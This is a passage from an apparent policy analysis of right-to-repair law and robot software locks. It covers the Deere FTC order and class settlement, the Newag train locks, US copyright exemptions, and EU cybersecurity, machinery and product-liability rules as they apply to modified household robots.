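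In *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, the FTC's chairman, Ferguson (2026), expects that by the end of 2026 farmers will have everything that dealers have now. Farmers may have to wait longer for the tools to reprogram some engines. These engines, used in some Deere machines, are made by another company, which the public version of the order doesn't name, and Deere needs that company's approval before it can release the tools.

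The order needs the judge's signature to take full legal force, and the FTC still listed the case as pending in late July. Deere has agreed to comply in the meantime.

The order also shows how a manufacturer can share a powerful tool without giving strangers control. Deere may check a user's credentials and confirm that the user is authorised to work on a particular machine. It may require a mechanic to have the owner's consent, but may not make that consent unreasonably hard to obtain. By 31 December Deere must provide a way to diagnose and reprogram machines offline. This helps farmers with no signal in the field, and could allow repairs when Deere's servers are down, unless the tool still has to contact them to log in.

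But the order's standard for repair is "factory specifications". It covers calibrating a machine to those specifications and reinstalling its embedded software, but requires nothing that would let a farmer write replacement software. The owner can have Deere's software reinstalled on a new control unit, but has no right to install different software instead.

### The farmers' own lawsuit

Farmers had brought a separate class action in 2022. Under the proposed settlement, Deere would pay $99 million to people who had paid for dealer repairs since January 2018 and would provide repair tools for ten years (Arnold & Porter, *John Deere's $99 Million Settlement and the Right to Repair Landscape*, 2026).

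Many farmers think this is a poor deal. Farm Action's *John Deere Settlement* (2026) points out that lawyers' fees could take $45 million and their expenses another $6 million. That would leave at most $48 million for more than 200,000 people, or about $240 each if everyone claimed. Those who stay in the class also give up the right to sue over the same conduct, even if they claim nothing. But Tsai's *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (2026) quotes a report that the fund equals 26% to 53% of the estimated overcharges, whereas such settlements usually recover 5% to 15%.

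404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* prefers the FTC's agreement because it has firmer price terms and continuing oversight, and leaves farmers free to sue. Deere had signed voluntary agreements with farm groups, but these were hard to enforce, and the tools it offered under them were often unavailable, expensive or worse than the dealers' versions. The farmers and Deere have since agreed that the two settlements cover in substance the same repair tools, according to Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026).

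The class settlement also limits changes to core software and factory performance settings, according to RFD-TV's *Deere Settlement Gives Farmers Repair Claim Deadline Window*. Farmers who sued over access to software therefore negotiated a deal that excludes changing a machine's function.

The dispute is now over the settlement payments. Jared Wilson, a Missouri farmer who had helped lead the case, asked the court to suspend the settlement deadlines. He had examined the records of 13 farms and found missing invoices, duplicates, and repairs assigned to farmers who had already sold the machine, according to Martin's *Farmer Seeks Delay in John Deere Settlement Deadlines* (2026). DTN Progressive Farmer's *Judge Denies Farm Challenge to $99M John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (2026) reported on 7 December that a federal judge had rejected the request. Claims are due by 31 December, and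 a hearing on the settlement's fairness is set for 19 January 2027.

Few farmers seem to be using the new tool, PRO Service. A year after its launch, Deere counted about a thousand daily users, according to a Wired report that Tsai quotes. Wired's reporter thought many customers didn't know about it. But a daily count understates how many people rely on the tool, since most owners need it only when something breaks.

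### Emissions controls and the difference between repairing and removing

Modern diesel engines inject a fluid into the exhaust to break down harmful nitrogen oxides. If this system fails, the engine's software first cuts power and may eventually slow the machine to a crawl, so the owner has to get the system fixed. Getting the machine working normally again requires an override tool, which Deere and other manufacturers for years gave only to dealers. They said that giving it to anyone else would violate the Clean Air Act's ban on tampering with emissions controls.

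In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2026) told manufacturers that they had misread the law. Anyone may temporarily override the controls to repair the machine, and the ban gives manufacturers no reason to withhold the tool. The EPA also warned manufacturers against building an override that owners could leave on permanently, so its guidance covers restoring the controls but not removing them.

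Sources disagree about how much the guidance changed. John Deere's *Why EPA Guidance Matters for Farmers and Equipment Owners* describes it as a change from the agency's earlier position and notes that Deere had asked for it in June 2025. Farm Equipment's *EPA Issues Guidance on Self-Repair of Nonroad Engines* quotes the equipment distributors' association, whose first reading was that neither the law nor normal practice had changed. If the distributors are right, manufacturers could have shared the tool years earlier. Deere planned to add the override to PRO Service in March. EPA's *Freedom to Fix* lists further guidance from July for shops that repair road vehicles.

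As with TP-Link's routers, companies had responded to a narrow legal duty by imposing a much broader restriction that also suited their business, and nothing changed until the regulator objected.

### The tractors stolen from Ukraine

In spring 2022 Russian troops took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol, CNN reported. Some travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves could not start them because someone had locked them remotely. Satellite tracking showed where the machines were. CNN's source said the thieves were looking for people who could get around the lock.

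Manufacturers can fairly cite this as evidence for keeping control of the software. The thieves had the machines and time to work on them, and still could not simply drive them away. If a tool for resetting locks had been available without any check on its user, the thefts might have been profitable.

Farmers can cite the same event as evidence that someone can remotely stop a tractor while its owner is using it. The flaw in Shark's vacuums suggests that an intruder who obtained the right credentials could perhaps stop many tractors during harvest. A government could also order a manufacturer to disable machines in another country.

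The machines were stolen from the dealer's stock, so locking them helped the business that had lost them. The theft is good evidence for a remote lock that the owner controls, but much weaker evidence that the manufacturer should be able to use the lock without the owner's consent or that it should keep the owner from making repairs.

### Newag's trains

In 2022 several Impuls trains belonging to the Polish regional railway Koleje Dolnośląskie would not move after the independent workshop SPS overhauled them. The workshop could find no fault and hired three members of Dragon Sector, a Polish hacking team, to examine the software. The manufacturer, Newag, had competed for the overhaul contract.

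Dragon Sector extracted the code from the trains' control computers and published its findings in December 2023. In some trains, the software blocked the engines if the train had stood still for about ten days. In others, it contained the coordinates of Newag's competitors' workshops and blocked the train if it had spent about ten days at one of them. Replacing a part with one that had a new serial number could also trigger a lock. One train's software reported a broken compressor once a set date had passed, though the compressor worked. An undocumented sequence of button presses in the driver's cab released some of the locks.

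Newag denied putting any such functions into its trains. It suggested that a competitor might have interfered with the software, said that trains altered by hackers could be unsafe, and asked the authorities to consider taking them out of service. Dragon Sector replied that it had not altered the code. Newag then sued SPS and the researchers for copyright infringement and unfair competition. When the researchers gave an update at the Chaos Communication Congress in December 2024, the suits were undecided and Polish prosecutors were investigating the locks.

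SPS paid for the analysis, which is a reason to check it carefully. But Newag's explanation is hard to believe, because a rival workshop had little reason to plant a condition that disabled trains on its own premises and put its contract at risk. A digital signature on each version of the software could have helped a court determine whether Newag had approved the code.

A signature check would not have protected the railway, because software signed by Newag would have passed it. Tamper resistance would only have made the locks harder to find. Outsiders found the locks because they could read the code.

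Repairing the trains to factory specifications would not have helped either. If the locks were part of the software that Newag delivered, reinstalling that software would have restored them. The railway needed to remove a function, which most repair laws do not cover. A household would face the same problem with a robot that recorded conversations or stopped working after a visit to an independent repair shop. Lawmakers could define defects to include any function that disables a machine because of who repaired it, so that removing the function would count as a repair.

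### What Oregon and Colorado forbid

Oregon and Colorado passed limits on parts pairing in 2024, which took effect at the start of 2025 in Oregon and a year later in Colorado. The laws bar manufacturers from using pairing to disable a working replacement part, make the device perform worse with it, or display misleading warnings about it. Pairing remains legal, so a manufacturer can still require a new part to be calibrated.

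Apple opposed Oregon's rule, arguing that it would force companies to accept parts of unknown origin and so endanger customers' security. A counterfeit fingerprint sensor, for example, could accept the wrong finger. Oregon still did not allow pairing in general, but manufacturers need not supply tools that override anti-theft or privacy settings without the owner's permission. The state's penalties don't begin until July 2027, so it is too early to tell how manufacturers will respond.

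Both laws exempt motor vehicles, medical devices and video game consoles, among other products. Neither mentions robots. Oregon's law covers electronic goods generally used in the home, which would probably include a robot vacuum or 1X's NEO. It probably doesn't cover a Unitree G1 sold to a university, but Colorado's law may, since it isn't limited to household goods. A manufacturer that sold its humanoid as a medical device for the care of elderly people might be exempt from both.

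Colorado's 2023 repair law for farm equipment does not permit owners to permanently disable a safety warning system or take a machine out of compliance with emissions rules. A similar clause for robots could protect limits on force and speed and still let owners replace a joint.

### The ban on breaking digital locks

Even in states that require manufacturers to share repair tools, federal copyright law can stop an owner from bypassing a lock without those tools. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits breaking a technical lock that controls access to copyrighted work, and the software in a machine is copyrighted. The Library of Congress grants exemptions every three years on the advice of the US Copyright Office. The current exemptions date from October 2024.

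Owners may break a lock to diagnose, maintain or repair a device designed mainly for consumers. The exemption defines repair as returning the device to its original specifications, or to later ones the manufacturer has authorised. Owners of cars, tractors and other vehicles may also break a lock to make a lawful modification. American copyright law therefore gives a farmer more freedom to modify a tractor than a household has to modify its vacuum, although the tractor can do far more damage. The difference comes mostly from who requested each exemption and what evidence they brought, because the Library considers copyright, not danger.

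Household robots probably count as consumer devices, so their owners could break a lock to repair them but not to add a new ability. Factory robots have no repair exemption. In 2024 supporters asked for one covering commercial and industrial equipment, but the Library granted it only for machines that prepare food in shops and restaurants, such as ice-cream machines. A separate exemption lets researchers break locks in good faith to look for security flaws, which should cover much of the security research on Unitree's robots.

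A more important limit in practice is that the exemptions let people break a lock but don't lift the law's separate ban on distributing tools for doing so. An owner who can't write a jailbreak may therefore be allowed to use one that nobody can legally supply. The few people with the skill to help everyone else take the greatest legal risk.

The current exemptions expire in October 2027. The Copyright Office usually begins collecting requests more than a year ahead, so people who want an exemption for robots have little time left to ask.

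### The security argument against repair access

In May 2021 the FTC reported to Congress that there was "scant evidence" for manufacturers' justifications of repair restrictions. It had asked for data on injuries and the misuse of customers' information, but manufacturers supplied hardly any on injuries, and nothing showed that independent repairers misused customers' data more often than authorised ones. The finding undermines claims that independent mechanics are dangerous in general. But the FTC was looking mainly at phones, cars and appliances, which can't walk up to people, and there was little experience with household humanoids from which to collect data.

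Manufacturers can make a better argument about the tool itself, since software that can reprogram any joint controller is as useful to an attacker as to a mechanic. If only dealers have it, a manufacturer can train them, monitor how they use it and withdraw access. If every owner and repair shop can get it, someone will leak it or lose a laptop with it installed. A repair shop also has the robot to itself for hours and could install spyware that the customer would never notice. Even an honest mechanic could fit a replacement force sensor that reads 20% too low, which would make the robot push harder than its limit allows.

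Good evidence supports parts of this. The intruders at Petro Rabigh reprogrammed safety controllers using the same protocol as the plant's engineers. Car thieves use key-programming devices made for garages. In 2020 EPA staff estimated that owners had removed the emissions controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks over about a decade, mostly by reprogramming them. Many of those owners knew that the change was illegal and that other people would breathe the exhaust. Some robot owners would probably ignore a force limit too.

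But the same evidence counts against dealer-only tools. Truck owners got their software from unofficial suppliers while manufacturers were restricting their own repair tools, so the restriction obstructed honest mechanics without stopping the people it was aimed at. At Petro Rabigh, the missing authentication and the neglected key switch were bigger weaknesses than the engineers' access.

A robot maker can deal with much of the danger by making each copy of the tool work on only one robot at a time, and only with that owner's consent. A stolen copy would then be of little use against a robot in somebody else's home. When a force sensor is replaced, the robot could run a calibration test, such as pressing against a known weight, and accept any sensor that passed. The force limit would stay locked throughout, because replacing a sensor doesn't require changing the limit.

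### What taking robots apart has shown

In a 2021 study of industrial robot repair, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues took apart arms and controllers from Universal Robots and compared successive generations. Much of the hardware was the same or very similar, yet customers could not simply combine an older arm with a newer controller. The researchers concluded that the incompatibility came from the company's commercial choices and pushed customers to buy whole new robots instead of reusing working parts.

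The hardware comparison is better supported than the conclusion about motive. Two circuit boards can share most of their components and still differ in a way that matters for safety certification, and a manufacturer may not want to test every combination of old and new parts. But a customer can't judge these explanations without seeing inside both machines. Several of the authors worked for Alias Robotics, which has a commercial interest in the subject.

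The disassembly also exposed security flaws. An outsider who only tests a robot's network connections can miss a debugging port on a circuit board or a password stored in a memory chip. Such a password may work on every unit, like the shared key in Unitree's G1. Sealing the case and withholding spare parts make these flaws harder to find for independent researchers, who usually have to pay for the robots they break.

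## European law: who may modify a machine and who answers for it

US repair law mostly helps owners restore a machine to its manufacturer's design. European Union law sets security and safety rules for how manufacturers build machines. It puts few duties on owners unless they modify a machine for their business or sell modified machines commercially.

### Changes "not authorised by the user"

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for almost any product with software that can connect to a device or network. It covers household robots, vacuums, routers and printers. It also covers a manufacturer's cloud service if the product needs that service to perform one of its functions, so the server faults at DJI and Shark would have counted as faults in the vacuums. Cars and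 medical devices follow other rules. A company that sold its humanoid as a medical device would therefore be exempt from the Act, and might also be exempt from Oregon's limits on parts pairing.

Manufacturers must comply with most of the Act from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026 they have had to report any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting, including flaws in products they sold earlier. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). Under this rule, Ecovacs would probably have had to report the flaw that let a stranger drive its customers' vacuums in 2024. Unitree would not have had to report UniPwn or UniBLEed as exploited flaws, because researchers are the only people known to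 have used them.

One of the security requirements in Annex I of the Act obliges manufacturers to protect a product's commands, programs and settings against "any manipulation or modification not authorised by the user". An owner who installs other software has authorised the change, so the robot need not block it. If lawmakers had written "manufacturer" instead of "user", a robot that accepted its owner's firmware would have broken the rule.

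The wording also restricts the manufacturer. Narayanan suspected iLife of disabling his vacuum remotely because he had blocked its data collection. He had not authorised that, so a vacuum that allowed it would arguably fail the requirement. iLife could reply that he had accepted its terms of service or had left the update channel open. The annex does not settle how specific the user's permission has to be, or whose permission counts when a care home leases a robot and the leasing company, the staff and the residents could all claim to be the user.

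A lock that accepts only the manufacturer's signature would probably still comply. The robot has to keep out changes that the user has not authorised, but it does not have to accept every change that the user has authorised. OSADL's *Are there conflicts between CRA requirements and Open Source license obligations*, written by an association that promotes open-source software in industry, supports this reading. According to OSADL, the manufacturer "may" give users what they need to install modified software, as version 3 of the GPL requires. OSADL adds that the manufacturer may have to tailor this information to each user, as an owner key would, so that strangers can't use it against them.

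A robot maker therefore can't credibly claim that the Act forbids owner keys. But the Act gives owners no right to them, so the maker can still refuse to offer them.

A court could go further and find that a manufacturer-only lock leaves users unprotected against the manufacturer, because a household cannot undo a change that the manufacturer made without permission. That reading stretches the text, though, and until the European Court of Justice rules on it, manufacturers will mostly judge for themselves whether such locks comply. Robots don't need an outside assessor because they are not on the Act's lists of important and critical products, which include routers, operating systems and some interactive toys. According to the March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a product does not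 fall under those lists merely because it contains an operating system.

### Updates, resets and logs

Under the Act, security updates install automatically by default, but users must have an easy way to turn this off or postpone an update. Manufacturers must also deliver security updates separately from new features where that is technically feasible. The separation rule might have let Samsung's customers install the security fixes and keep the ability to unlock their phones, unless Samsung could show that separating the two was not feasible.

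The default of automatic updates does not apply where users would not reasonably expect them, for example in a factory where an update could interrupt work. An update could also interrupt a humanoid carrying a pan at home, and the option to postpone it helps only if the owner is there to use it.

Manufacturers have to fix security flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. IBF Solutions' *Cyber Resilience Act*, an article from a company that sells compliance software, stresses that five years is the minimum. Robotic systems often stay in use for ten to twenty years, so their makers may have to support them for much longer.

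Annex I also requires "the possibility to reset the product to its original state". This would help an owner whose robot an intruder has altered, but "original state" could mean the original firmware or only the factory settings. Restoring the original firmware may bring back known flaws and conflict with rollback protection. Restoring only the settings may leave an intruder's firmware in place, as with Cyclops Blink, which survived even official updates. Manufacturers will probably choose to reset only the settings because that is easier to build. Neither kind of reset helps against a function that the manufacturer put there.

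The Act also requires products to record security-related activity, such as access to data or changes to functions, and to let the user opt out. An owner can opt out to protect their privacy at home, but also to remove a force limit without the robot recording the change.

### Do the radio rules forbid unlocking?

Nearly every robot has Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so the EU's Radio Equipment Directive applies to it. Some people blamed the directive when Samsung removed bootloader unlocking. OSADL believes that the directive, unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, requires manufacturers to prevent users from loading non-compliant software.

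The rules in force since 1 August 2025 don't support this. They apply three parts of the directive to internet-connected equipment. According to the introduction to the Cyber Resilience Act, these parts deal with harm to networks, personal data and privacy, and fraud. None of them determines who may install software.

Another provision of the directive would require a device to accept only software that has been shown to comply in combination with that hardware. OSADL's description closely matches this provision. But the provision applies only to types of equipment that the European Commission selects in a separate act, and the August 2025 rules are not such an act.

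The EU's cybersecurity rules for radio equipment may encourage manufacturers to lock firmware. Under the supporting EN 18031 standards, a device should check that an update is genuine before installing it, and a single manufacturer key is the cheapest way to do that. A key held by the owner could also work, because the device would still verify every update.

Manufacturers won't be able to cite the radio rules for long. According to the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), the Commission aims to repeal them on 11 December 2027, when the Act takes over. Devices sold before then would stay under the radio rules, and newer ones would fall under the Act's requirement that names the user.

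### A record of every change to safety software

The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027, according to the European Commission and IBF Solutions. Its safety annex requires manufacturers to protect the software that a machine's safety depends on against accidental and intentional corruption. The machine must be able to identify the safety software it is running and must collect evidence of any "legitimate or illegitimate intervention" in its software. A log of each safety software version installed must remain available to authorities on request for five years after the upload.

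This adds tamper evidence to tamper resistance, and the word "legitimate" implies that some people will have good reason to change the software. The regulation does not let the owner switch off this record, whereas the Cyber Resilience Act requires an opt-out from logging. A robot covered by both laws must satisfy both, and Commission officials warn that meeting one doesn't automatically meet the other. A sensible design would let the owner switch off the general log but would keep a small, separate record of changes to the safety software. That record would have to survive a power cut and a factory reset, unlike the evidence at Petro Rabigh and the Polish heat plant.

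How much of a robot stays open depends on how much of its software counts as safety software. If only the force and speed limits in the motor controllers count, the owner can change almost everything else without leaving a log entry. If a humanoid's balance program and learned policy also count, because the robot could fall on someone without them, the manufacturer has to protect most of the robot. European engineers have been drafting a standard, prEN 50742, to turn the duties to protect against corruption into testable requirements. Manufacturers who follow it will be legally presumed to comply with those duties only after the EU publishes a reference to the finished standard in its Official Journal.

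It is also unclear which home robots the regulation covers. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that come under the EU's low-voltage or radio rules, so it probably doesn't cover robot vacuums. The maker of a housekeeping humanoid could argue that its robot is also an appliance. However, European authorities accepted the household robot standard ISO 13482 as a way of complying with the older machinery directive, which weakens that argument. If the argument succeeded, the duty to keep evidence of changes would apply to a factory robot arm but not to a humanoid used around small children at home.

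### When a modifier becomes a manufacturer

Both laws use the term "substantial modification" for a change that may give someone other than the original maker a manufacturer's duties. The Cyber Resilience Act defines this as a change to a product already on the market that affects its compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose.

Whether a modification is substantial doesn't depend on its size. In one example from the Commission's draft guidance, adding a "remember me" option at log-in is substantial because it stores credentials that a thief could steal. Putting faster memory into a server is not, if the server still does what its manufacturer foresaw. Repairs usually aren't substantial modifications for the same reason. A spare part identical to the original is exempt from the Act. A different part counts as a separate product and has to comply, but fitting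 it doesn't normally amount to a substantial modification of the robot.

A change that the manufacturer covered in its original risk assessment is not substantial either. The draft gives the example of a monitoring system with initially disabled automatic controls, where the manufacturer had already assessed the risks of switching them on. The draft's examples concern the manufacturer's own updates, but a robot maker that planned for owner keys from the start could argue that it foresaw owners installing their own software, which would reduce its customers' legal risk.

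According to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 22 CRA*, an owner who substantially modifies a product becomes a manufacturer under the Act only if they also make the modified product available on the market, which means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. The 2022 proposal, reproduced in *Article 16* (2022), lacked this condition, so somebody who installed open firmware on their own vacuum could have had to produce the same paperwork as the company that built it. The introduction to the final text also confirms that a public body may modify products exclusively for its own use.

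The Commission's final guidance of 27 July 2026 limits the burden on modifiers who become manufacturers. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, if the change doesn't affect the security of the whole product, the modifier is responsible only for the changed part and the original manufacturer for the rest. This might apply to a new gripper with its own firmware, but almost certainly not to a new operating system on the main computer, since every other program depends on it.

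The final guidance also seems less strict than the draft about older machines. Under the draft, a manufacturer that substantially modified a product from before December 2027 had to comply with the Act in full. Under the final version, nobody has to bring the entire product into compliance because of such a change, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Like the draft, the final guidance is the Commission's interpretation and does not bind the courts.

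The Machinery Regulation defines the change more narrowly but applies to more of the people who make one. The manufacturer must not have foreseen the change, and it must create a new hazard or increase a risk so much that the machine needs new protective devices or new measures to keep it stable or strong. Whoever makes such a change becomes the manufacturer, even if they never sell the machine, unless they are a non-professional user modifying their own machine for their own use. A restaurant that raised the speed limit on its kitchen robot could therefore have to assess the robot's safety and declare that it complies, while a family that did the same would not.

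### Liability for a modified product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they were not careless. The Commission's officials note that manufacturers are also liable for defects caused by their updates or by their failure to supply an update.

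Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service commercially, is liable as if they were its manufacturer. They can avoid liability by showing that the defect was in a part their change did not affect. The original manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. But if an intruder uses a security flaw in the manufacturer's software to make a robot hit someone, the intruder's role does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim.

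If an owner removes a robot's force limit and the robot then breaks a visitor's wrist, the visitor could sue the owner under national negligence law, but the owner may have neither money nor insurance. The manufacturer has more money. To win against it, the visitor would have to argue that the robot was defective because the limit was too easy to remove. The visitor could make this argument because courts take reasonably foreseeable use into account. If courts accepted it readily, every manufacturer would have a reason to lock the whole robot. If the owner could remove the limit only with a signed command and a button press, the manufacturer would have a good argument that removal was not too easy, and the record of the command would help the visitor's case against the owner.

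### One robot, kept and then sold

Suppose Marta buys a connected household robot in 2028. She replaces the software on its main computer with open firmware that doesn't use the manufacturer's cloud, and leaves the motor controllers unchanged. After two years, she sells the robot to a neighbour. Replacing the software is probably a substantial modification under the Cyber Resilience Act unless the manufacturer planned for it. The table compares her position with that of two businesses that make substantial modifications.

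| Who does what | Cyber Resilience Act | Machinery Regulation, if it covers the robot | Product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta changes the robot and keeps it | No duties | No duties, as a private user changing her own machine | Not liable as a manufacturer |
| Marta sells it once to a neighbour | Probably no duties, because the sale isn't commercial | Unclear, because the exception covers her own use | Probably not liable as a manufacturer |
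| A restaurant changes its robot and keeps it | No duties | A manufacturer's duties | Possibly liable as a manufacturer, because it uses the robot in its business |
| A shop changes robots and sells them | A manufacturer's duties for the changed part or the whole robot | A manufacturer's duties | Liable as a manufacturer |

Marta's sale is the least certain case. The introduction to the Cyber Resilience Act treats charging a price as one sign of commercial activity. But the Blue Guide, the Commission's general handbook on product rules, does not normally count occasional sales by hobbyists as commercial. If Marta bought, changed and resold a robot every month, she would be in the same position as the shop.

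Now suppose Marta sells the robot to a second-hand dealer, who offers it for sale without touching its software. Marta modified the robot and the dealer supplies it commercially, but neither did both, so on the wording of Article 22 neither is clearly the manufacturer. The original company would say it isn't responsible for software it never saw.

The Act does not appear to oblige Marta to mention the new firmware, so the neighbour may not know that the manufacturer's updates will no longer install. Marta could avoid this by resetting the robot before the sale, provided the reset restores the manufacturer's software. A start-up warning like the one on a Pixel would protect the neighbour even if Marta didn't reset it.

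### Immunity or a licence

In 2011, long before these laws, the law professor Ryan Calo argued that personal computers had flourished partly because their makers rarely had to pay for what other people's software did. A crashing program lost data, and US courts seldom award damages for purely economic losses of that kind, but a robot running someone else's program can injure people. Calo feared that manufacturers would respond to that risk of liability by selling closed robots that did only a few approved jobs, and that the field would lose outsiders' inventions.

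Calo proposed giving makers of open robots limited immunity for harm that results from what users do with them. The manufacturer would still be liable for faults in the robot itself. US law already gives comparable protection to gun manufacturers and to websites that carry other people's posts.

That line is hard to draw for a robot that learns. If an owner retrains the policy and the robot then scalds a child, the cause could be the owner's demonstrations, a weakness in the manufacturer's original model, or a camera that misjudges distance in dim light. The comparison with websites is also weak, because a post does not usually injure a bystander physically. Immunity would leave the injured person with only the owner to sue and give the manufacturer less reason to build limits that are hard to remove.

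A narrower immunity would address some of these objections. A manufacturer could qualify by locking the force and speed limits and recording who changes them. It would then be protected when the owner's software caused the harm, but not when the limits failed. European law already gives manufacturers some of this protection, since they can defend themselves by showing that the defect arose after the sale, but the burden of proof is on them.

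Soon after Calo, Diana Cooper proposed a "sufficiently and selectively open" licence for the robot's software. It would let people modify the robot for most purposes but prohibit harmful ones, and it would shift responsibility to a user who broke the terms. A manufacturer could adopt it at once because it needs no new legislation.

But a licence, like Unitree's request that buyers avoid dangerous modifications, does little to stop someone who already intends to hurt people. It also has to be enforced, and a manufacturer may not want to sue its own customers. It would also conflict with the licensing of software that most robots already use. The GPL, which covers Linux, does not let a distributor restrict how people use the program, so a robot maker could apply Cooper's terms only to its own code. An owner could do something the terms forbid, such as fitting a weapon, while running only Linux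 and their own programs.

Neither proposal would cover the visitor's medical bills, but compulsory insurance could, as it does for cars. Owners would have to insure the robot before removing a safety limit, and the insurer could use the robot's record to check what they had changed.
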